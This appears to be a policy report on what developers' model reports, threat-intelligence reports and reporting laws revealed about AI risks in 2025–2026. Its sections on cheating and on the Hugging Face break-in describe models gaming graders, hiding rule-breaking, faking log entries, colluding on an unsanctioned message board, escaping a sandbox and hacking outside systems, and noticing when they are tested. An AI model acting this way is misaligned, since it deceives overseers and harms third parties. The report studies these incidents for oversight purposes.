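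Another test used real flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had already fixed. Anthropic gave each model 50 groups of crashes and asked it to build an attack that could run code of its choice. Opus 4.6 could exploit only one flaw, and did so unreliably, while Mythos Preview exploited four. Mythos Preview nearly always settled on the same two highly exploitable flaws, whichever crash it started from. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, the layer that confines an attack to one part of the browser, so these were not complete attacks.

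Outside testers found that an early version of the model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But it failed in a simulation of industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) compares Anthropic's claims with the public evidence. Epoch combined about 15 hacking tests, most of which measure exploit-writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

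Sceptics had pointed out that the two models got similar scores. Epoch says this is because some comparisons used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

Epoch could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use through Project Glasswing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

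If AISLE is right, a warning about finding flaws came too late, because anyone could already download a model that could find them. AISLE's result isn't conclusive, though, because recognising a flaw in code known to contain one is easier than searching a whole program. The warning about exploits was more valuable because open models were still poor at writing them in April, and within months GLM-5.3 could write them to attack Firefox.

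Epoch's review takes several of its scores from the reports of the developers it checks. The four tests that contributed most to Mythos Preview's lead include Anthropic's own test on flaws in cryptocurrency contracts, but also AISI's network exercises, so the result doesn't depend only on Anthropic's claims.

IAPS notes that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026, so outsiders were not surprised that the next model improved further. They were surprised by how much it improved. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on long simulated attacks and continued progress on short puzzles. AISI could test the model because Anthropic gave it access. A government with no such institute had little to go on at first besides Anthropic's own account.

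### OpenAI's critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not deploy a "High" model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A "Critical" model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

A model counts as Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a broad goal.

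These ratings rose quickly. OpenAI still rated its hacking risk "medium" in February 2025, and a year later it deployed its first model at the High level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was then unreleased. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the company released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

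Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of Chrome flaws on which the leading American models had averaged 76.2% in July. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August. Astra did far better on the new test than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

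Experts then tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that took control of the host computer's command line when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the system. OpenAI did not name either product. That is sensible while the flaws remain unfixed, but outside defenders can't tell from the announcement which systems need attention.

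Ordinary customers would have struggled to discover all this in September, because OpenAI's results came from a version with special access for security work. In OpenAI's tests, the standard model refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As safeguards improve, outsiders depend more on developers' reports, unless they can get the safeguards switched off, as CAISI and AISI do.

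OpenAI gave notice on 7 August, 27 days before release. In October, Epoch AI estimated that, for hacking, open models follow six to seven months after release. If an open model follows on that schedule, the 27 days lengthen the warning time by 13 to 15%.

### Biological weapons

Developers tightened their safeguards for biology a year earlier and on weaker evidence. Anthropic did so when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model could give a novice serious help with a weapon, though it had not established this. OpenAI recalled in 2026 that, a month after Anthropic's release, it had described the extra safeguards, outside experts and security controls it was bringing in as its models approached the High level for biology.

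The Mythos Preview report describes two thresholds that Anthropic uses. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. The second concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

Anthropic found it "hard to be confident" about the first threshold but still applied strong filters. It judged that the model had not crossed the second. In one trial, people with biology doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario, and every plan had critical shortcomings, whereas experts could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. The experts who probed the model found it strong at combining published knowledge but weak at judging which new ideas would work.

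Other results were mixed. Mythos Preview helped people write a better laboratory protocol for a difficult but already published virus. It came close to leading experts at designing biological sequences, which no earlier model in that test had done. But it was worse than two earlier Claude models at getting orders past DNA-synthesis screening. That might reassure companies that sell synthetic DNA, though a single test of one model isn't a reason for them to be less careful.

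These findings would only partly fill in NTIA's template, in which officials ask how much training a person still needs with a model's help. Anthropic's first threshold addresses nearly the same question, and almost a year after tightening its safeguards, the company still could not answer it confidently. Anthropic also measures a model's help against the tools available in 2023, so officials can learn something about how much the danger has grown since then, but less about what one new model adds.

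Anthropic ran the trials on a version without safeguards. Outsiders could not have got these results from a model on sale, because its filters would have blocked most of the same questions.

### Cheating, concealment and awareness of tests

Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, meaning the one that behaved most as Anthropic intended. It also thought the model probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment. Both can be true because people give a more capable model harder jobs and watch it less closely, and its rare mistakes can do more damage.

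The model cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In a timed task, it moved the work outside the part the clock measured. In a forecasting task, it found the data the grader used to check answers and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these runs from the scores.

In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions of the model in internal use broke a rule and tried to hide it. One obtained an exact answer by a forbidden method, then reasoned that the answer it submitted should not be too accurate. Another edited files without permission and kept the edits out of the change history. Anthropic found no clear cases in the final version.

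These percentages come from Anthropic's own transcripts, so outsiders could not have calculated them. Anthropic gave staff wide access to the model on 24 February after a 24-hour review, and later admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were. A summary of internal risks sent to California that week would have lacked the most important behavioural finding.

Anthropic published a separate assessment of whether the model might sabotage the company's work or safeguards. The company rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The concealment therefore probably didn't meet SB 53's definition of a reportable deception, which requires a materially increased catastrophic risk.

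METR had already found many cases of cheating when it reviewed GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). The review relied on OpenAI's cooperation, including the company's answers to a list of questions about whether the results might be misleading.

OpenAI published a more striking figure after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It took the hardest tasks from the hacking test those agents had been working on and added surrounding systems that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56% of tests when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra never did (OpenAI). The 56% figure would have been an excellent warning before July, but OpenAI designed the test only after the break-in, so the figure is more useful for deciding what to test for next.

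Astra's score of zero is encouraging but hard to interpret. In November 2026 METR researchers examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Models often noticed that a setting looked fake or that a task contained bait, according to METR's *Notes*. A model may leave bait alone because it recognises it as bait. Governments should therefore put less weight on a good result in a behavioural test than on a bad one.

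### How fast is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview also covers how much the model helps build its successors. If AI speeds up AI research, governments have less time between one warning and the next.

Anthropic combined many tests into a capability index, then drew one line through its models' earlier scores and another through the later ones. The second line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on where it began, so Anthropic's progress had clearly sped up. The company attributed this to discoveries that its human researchers had made without much help from AI, but it could not publish the details.

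Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic put the effect on overall progress at less than a factor of two, because research also needs computing power for experiments. It thought staff would need roughly ten times more help before progress doubled. The implied effect is easy to work out if one assumes that progress grows as a power *ε* of researchers' output. Doubling then takes a fortyfold increase in output:

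40^*ε* = 2, so *ε* ≈ 0.19

4^0.19 ≈ 1.3

On Anthropic's estimates, work that once took 13 months would take about ten. These estimates depend entirely on the staff survey, and METR (2026) notes that the report itself urges a great deal of caution about the fourfold figure. METR later got unusual access to the company to study the same question. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

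OpenAI then published figures of a kind that companies normally keep secret. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts:

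loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the test text, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave that token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

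OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on internal code it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Outsiders already had some evidence of faster progress. Epoch AI found from public tests that the best models' scores had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. But outsiders couldn't see what was happening in pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as the first information from a closed developer to confirm that pretraining had not stalled.

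The sevenfold figure looks less dramatic in context. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, writes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models improved enormously in that time, mostly through later stages of training, so a government that watched only the loss would have missed nearly all of the improvement. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the sharp bend comes from how OpenAI measured loss, though he doubts this.

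The pseudonymous LessWrong writer gw (2026) thinks public information already explained most of the bend. In *gw's Shortform*, gw argues that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that it then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This seems plausible, and it would mean that the new rate partly reflects catching up, which can't continue for long.

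The main capability indices show no matching bend. To explain this mismatch, METR researchers hypothesized in December that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). An official could reasonably have concluded from loss that stronger models were coming soon, but would have needed other tests to find out which abilities would improve, such as hacking or biology.

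Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The data include three internal models from August, September and November that the company had not released. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model on sale, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Such data give governments better early warning than a model report at release.

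### Which disclosures did a law require?

OpenAI disclosed its loss record even though no reporting law required it to. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. The table sorts the other main disclosures by whether they were voluntary or required by law.

| Disclosure | Date | Did a law require it? | Could users of the released model have found it? |
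|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter safeguards for biology | May and June 2025 | No | They could notice the filters, but not the test results |
| Mythos Preview's exploit-writing | 7 April 2026 | At most a summary | No, there was no general release |
| Concealment by early versions | 7 April 2026 | Probably not | No, the final version behaved differently |
| Astra may be Critical | 7 August 2026 | No | No, OpenAI had not released it |
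| Astra is Critical | 1 September 2026 | At most a summary, by 3 September | Partly, but safeguards blocked most attempts |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 22 November 2026 | No | No |

SB 53 requires only summaries, so most of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, which runs to more than 240 pages, was voluntary. Both companies were publishing similar reports before 2026, so it is hard to identify any finding here that would have stayed secret without the law. The law matters more for a company that would otherwise publish late or not at all.

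Anthropic also keeps its voluntary safety policy separate from the framework it wrote to comply with the law. Anthropic says its decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general sale did not follow from the voluntary policy either.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so it may not have covered Mythos Preview. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than that in a single training run, and often far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier, 机器之心 reports. Mythos Preview may still have passed the threshold once later fine-tuning is counted. If it didn't, California's law did not require a model report for the model behind the year's most important early warning about hacking. The EU's lower threshold is more likely to cover such a model.

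## What do developers' reports on malicious use reveal?

Developers' threat intelligence reports describe how people have tried to misuse models already on sale, which model reports can't do. They show that attackers handed more of their work to AI agents over 2025 and 2026, mostly without using the strongest models. They also contain early evidence that some of these attackers run other models on their own machines, where no developer can monitor them.

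### How developers catch misuse

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company gets leads on malicious use from automated tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user is. The company bans the accounts, adjusts its safeguards, and shares what it learned with governments, partners and the public where it thinks this is relevant.

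The automated tools include classifiers, programs that scan conversations for signs of prohibited use. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. It had stopped every exchange on the subject, but Anthropic investigated further because the work was meant for a military research institute. The company found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities and other affected AI companies. The operator returned within days, according to Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

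A single conversation often contains too little evidence to identify malicious use. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards did less well when the developer split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. Investigators can connect such tasks only if the company has kept the conversations. The virology platform hid its content by using a service that retains no data.

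Some attackers also reveal who they are. Users at three Iranian propaganda institutions used foreign phone numbers to hide their identities, then told Claude their employers and job titles. Other leads came from outsiders. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about a Kenyan political campaign, and a group that investigates Russian mercenaries pointed Anthropic to a radio propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

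Google can also study attacks from the victim's side, because its subsidiary Mandiant helps companies after a break-in. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on both Mandiant's work and activity in Google's Gemini models.

### What attackers did with the models

The most disputed case comes from Anthropic, which reported in November 2025 that a suspected Chinese state group had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. According to the training company AI CERTs, Claude carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, and some researchers urged caution because there was little independent validation. Anthropic had not published technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders could have compared with their own records. It acknowledged that Claude sometimes invented login details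 or overstated what it had found, so the 90% figure does not measure Claude's share of the useful work.

Anthropic's September 2026 report partly answers the criticism. It includes indicators (traces that defenders can search for) for many of its cases, and Anthropic writes that every class of attacker it investigated has since adopted the same way of working. But indicators from new cases can't verify the earlier one, and the 90% figure still depends on Anthropic's interpretation of its own logs.

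A Russian espionage case has better support. Anthropic links the attackers to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian state hacking group, and counted more than 20 targets, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They included ministries, embassies and drone makers. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. People stepped in mostly to refine the agents' instructions. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African agency. Anthropic disrupted the activity and shared intelligence with authorities where it thought this appropriate. In July, Microsoft had already described one of the group's methods, an attack through hotel WiFi. That supports Anthropic's account of the break-ins, but not its account of how much Claude contributed.

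In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14. The activist reached Claude with access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the requests appeared to come from legitimate businesses. The activist used Claude to help write the attack code and a search engine that let anyone look up supporters of a political movement by name. Anthropic says it disrupted the operation, but banning someone from Claude doesn't take down a search engine that is already online.

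The fourth case dates from May 2026, when Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that the company had for the first time found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks that finding it may have prevented this. Anthropic had published its warning about Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits only a month earlier, so at least one attacker was already using AI to develop exploits at about the time defenders heard of the danger.

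Anthropic also published five biological cases, which it believes no company had done before. In one, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these two models gave mostly clerical help. It does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm, and the same research could help detect a natural pandemic early. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

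A government could not have learned any of this from testing a model. Tests can show whether a model would help a virologist, but not that virologists at particular institutions are going to some trouble to use it.

### From writing help to whole attacks

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024 and had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). At that point, the attackers it described were adding AI to their existing methods. For example, a scam network apparently in Cambodia wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes (OpenAI).

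A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported real attacks in which malware used AI to change its behaviour while running. Google's February 2026 update was more modest, describing productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. By May, Google was describing "industrial-scale" use. In September, Anthropic reported that AI had carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations it described.

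In March 2026, Microsoft's researchers found that most malicious use of AI still consisted of generating text, code or media, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Warns AI Is Accelerating Phishing, Malware, and Identity Fraud* (2026). This less alarming finding is compatible with Anthropic's, because Anthropic picks its most notable cases and Microsoft was describing typical misuse.

A less selective source is the set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% of these accounts (560) were used for writing malware with AI, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The set still excludes malicious users whom Anthropic did not detect.

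Anthropic found that attackers still chose the targets and decided how to profit themselves, and that a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. Most of the attacks began in familiar ways, with stolen passwords, unpatched equipment or deceptive emails, but they took less labour and time. In one case, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A hospital that reads these reports would find little new security work to do, but it would learn that it has less time to notice an intruder.

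### When misuse moves to open-weight models

Some of the people developers caught were also using models that ran on private computers. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform used local models to write dossiers on the owners of phone numbers. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the platform kept running. A Chinese military researcher used Claude to write software for attacking air defences and connected that software to a self-hosted model.

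OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) adds that China's strategy for "cyber special operations", its covert online campaigns, emphasises running Chinese open-weight models locally. OpenAI learned of this strategy because someone associated with Chinese law enforcement tried to use ChatGPT to plan such an operation.

Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person. Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same with requests from engineers building a case system for a Chinese police bureau. Both customers had chosen a Chinese developer's model, so Anthropic would never have known about them if their requests hadn't been forwarded to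 Claude.

All this evidence concerns people who left a trace with a closed developer. It omits attackers who use only downloaded models, so the reports can show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

Many attackers still go to great lengths to use closed models. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. Others run attacks at a victim's expense, using access keys they have stolen or bought from brokers. OpenAI noted that two Chinese influence operations had used ChatGPT to criticise American AI, and could not say why they hadn't used Chinese models. As long as closed models are better than open ones, or free to anyone with a stolen key, developers will probably keep seeing a good deal of misuse.

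Stronger safeguards may reduce how much misuse developers see. When Claude would refuse a request, the virology platform sent it to a more permissive model from another company. But the bird flu researcher stayed on Anthropic's weaker models, where the company could read the exchanges. Refusing fewer requests in order to observe more misuse seems a bad trade in biology, since the help itself could be catastrophic. It is more defensible for political propaganda, which people can write without AI and which rarely finds much of an audience.

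As with other warnings, knowledge of attackers' methods and targets stays useful after they switch from a closed model to an open one. Russian spies who switch will still be interested in drone makers and hotel WiFi suppliers. A list of the spies' internet addresses also stays useful until they change them. Descriptions of their malware go out of date faster because their agents keep rewriting it, which they could do with any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

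If malicious users moved to open models, investigators would lose their early view of operations. Anthropic often catches influence operations while people are still planning them and writing the material, whereas a social media company usually sees only the posts. Investigators would also lose the conversations in which users reveal their employers, and much of the evidence of how much AI helped. They can sometimes infer that attackers used AI from the traces they leave. For example, Microsoft found emoji in a North Korean group's code, but an attacker can easily delete those.

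Governments lose less information about misuse when people use an open-weight model through a hosting company, which could keep records and look for misuse as closed developers do. When people run the model on their own machines, governments would depend more on victims and on security firms such as Mandiant, and would hear about an attack later.

Public reports may come too late to help prepare for open models. Anthropic's September report covers activity from December 2025 onwards. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of that activity involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. The best Claude model an attacker could have used in January was Opus 4.5, and by spring DeepSeek V4 Pro had matched it on short hacking tasks. So by the time the public read about the earliest cases, anyone could download a model with many of the same skills. Authorities may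 have heard sooner, since Anthropic shares some of its findings privately.

The same report contains a more direct warning about an open model. Before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Anthropic saw Z.ai's researchers using another American developer's best model to collect answers to hacking challenges. They had tried Fable first and given up because of its safeguards. An official who knew this could have guessed that GLM-5.3 would be good at hacking, but Anthropic published this information only after Z.ai had announced the model. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account of its competitor against the logs.

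### How much weight can the reports bear?

Developers choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic states that its examples "aren't typical misuse". Developers may also have a stake in what they report. One of the two Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's June 2026 report blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills, and accounts connected to the other spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI called the targeting significant, although it found almost no audience for the posts. OpenAI needs data centres and benefits if readers associate criticism of them with Beijing. Its findings may well be right, however, and X had independently suspended some of the accounts.

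Developers also see only part of an operation. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America built around a fake research centre. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them produce campaign material with its models. OpenAI placed the campaign in the second-highest of its six categories of reach, the first time it had put a case at that level. Operators reporting to a superior have an incentive to exaggerate their success, so their claims need checking against what news outlets published.

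Outside evidence supports some of the reported cases. Anthropic's account of a commercial surveillance company is consistent with a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories, which had obtained the company's brochure from leaked Colombian military files. Most cases lack such evidence, and outsiders can confirm a fake website or a stolen database more easily than they can confirm what the model contributed.

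The published totals aren't comparable across companies because they count different things. OpenAI counts networks and Anthropic counts accounts, while Microsoft counted more than 200 instances of AI-generated content from foreign adversaries in July 2025 (California Insider's *Microsoft*). One propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. At that rate, Anthropic's 832 banned accounts would belong to about 29 people. A count could also rise because a company has more users or has become better at catching misuse.

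No reporting law requires developers to disclose most of this information. The theft of a political party's donor records falls far below California's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The EU's broader definition might cover the French-speaking activist's theft of about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, if the AI Office treated it as a breach of fundamental rights. Even then, the developer would have to report the theft to the AI Office but would not have to publish anything.

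Developers could therefore stop publishing these reports whenever they liked. A modest law could require them to give governments regular figures in a common unit, such as the number of separate actors banned, along with the models those actors used and any sign that they also ran open-weight models. The data on open-weight use would be incomplete, but it could give officials some idea of how quickly misuse is moving to models where developers can't see it.

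## Did the reporting laws catch the AI agent break-ins of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, AI developers had to explain attacks that nobody had ordered, in which their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. California's reporting law did not require OpenAI to report the largest of these attacks, according to a state official. EU law probably did, though lawyers disagree.

### The attack on Hugging Face

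Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a break-in that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face had told law enforcement but did not know which model the attacker had used, or even whether it was closed or open-weight. Its staff first tried to study the attack with closed models, whose safeguards rejected the requests because they contained real attack code. They then switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and used it to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

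OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. According to its August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate odd activity on their research systems. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

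OpenAI (2026) announced the connection the next day. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block such work switched off. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable internal model. They escaped an environment meant to keep them offline, then broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them cheat on the test.

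AI executives soon demanded more detail. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but would not say when it would publish it. The report appeared on 26 August, the same day as an outside investigation by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They already had a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated grader would read their logs and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face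 mainly to learn how the grader worked.

OpenAI's grader made no such check, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI chose the period the investigators could study, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with them, one of which it had added. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or how well the company had investigated and repaired the damage. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. It removed some details of how the internal model was trained and used, and Wijk and colleagues say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

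The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. That was too much to read in the time, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them. They also couldn't run the internal model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

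The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to search a developer's training data for similar incidents. In this case, the investigation did not cover whether there was a broader pattern, or the events of May, when agents first began leaving each other messages. Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode as saying that what OpenAI knew and when is still an "open question". That question is central to a reporting law because the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident.

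### Other developers' break-ins

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped test environments. It warned that models from Google DeepMind, Meta and others might have escaped too.

The warning proved right. By early September, Meta and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic's cases came from hacking exercises that a partner had accidentally left online. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) identifies the Meta model as Muse Spark. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a hacking test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had found information online and guessed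 login details that it treated as allowed in the test.

OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed episode in May, in which agents took over a German website.

The models differed in how far they knew they were breaking rules. Anthropic's partner had told Claude it was in a simulation, and Gemini apparently thought it was within the limits of its test. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was not allowed and joined in anyway. If any of the summer's break-ins met California's definition of a critical safety incident, the Hugging Face attack probably did.

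### Did California's law apply?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the attack on Hugging Face with each of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident and concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack.

Three of the categories require physical injury or huge damage. Nobody was hurt, so the categories for access to a model's weights and for loss of control don't apply, even though hundreds of agents secretly worked together for days. Hugging Face lost credentials, some internal data and copies of four private code repositories, which is far too little to count as a catastrophe.

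The fourth category does not require an injury, but it applies only if the model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote their analysis in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August investigation found that they had. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated grader, never a person. Still, the first condition looks easier to meet than it did in July. A company could argue that cheating a grader isn't deceiving the developer, but the grader was OpenAI's, and anyone there who checked those logs would have seen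 the same false entries.

The second condition is also arguably met, because SB 53's exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking ability. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that overstates the exclusion.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that better hacking skills increase the potential consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI. An attack that injured nobody and cost little is also far from one that kills 50 people. However, the law lists both an autonomous cyberattack and a model's escape from its developer's control as ways a catastrophe could happen. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that it revealed no greater risk.

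California interpreted SB 53 narrowly. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before the investigators published their evidence of faked logs. Cal OES later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

That is a reasonable limit for ordinary cybersecurity incidents. If criminals steal an AI company's payroll data, governments learn nothing from the theft about what the company's models can do. But at Hugging Face the models were the attackers, and the incident showed what they could do and how their developer had failed to contain them. The agency may have read the law correctly, but in defending itself it didn't explain why the law should leave out such a case.

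State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack because it gave the state several ways to act. He was running for Congress when he said this and had an interest in defending the vetoed bill. But OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has also called for strengthening SB 53.

California might not have learned much from a compulsory report anyway. If the reporting period had started on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, but OpenAI published more than such a report must contain on 21 July.

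### Did the EU's rules apply?

OpenAI disclosed the events to the EU's AI Office as well as to the public, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026). The article argues that the attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) warns that many terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined. Nobody died in the Hugging Face break-in, and it isn't obvious that a few days of emergency repairs count as serious harm to property, one of the harms the Act lists.

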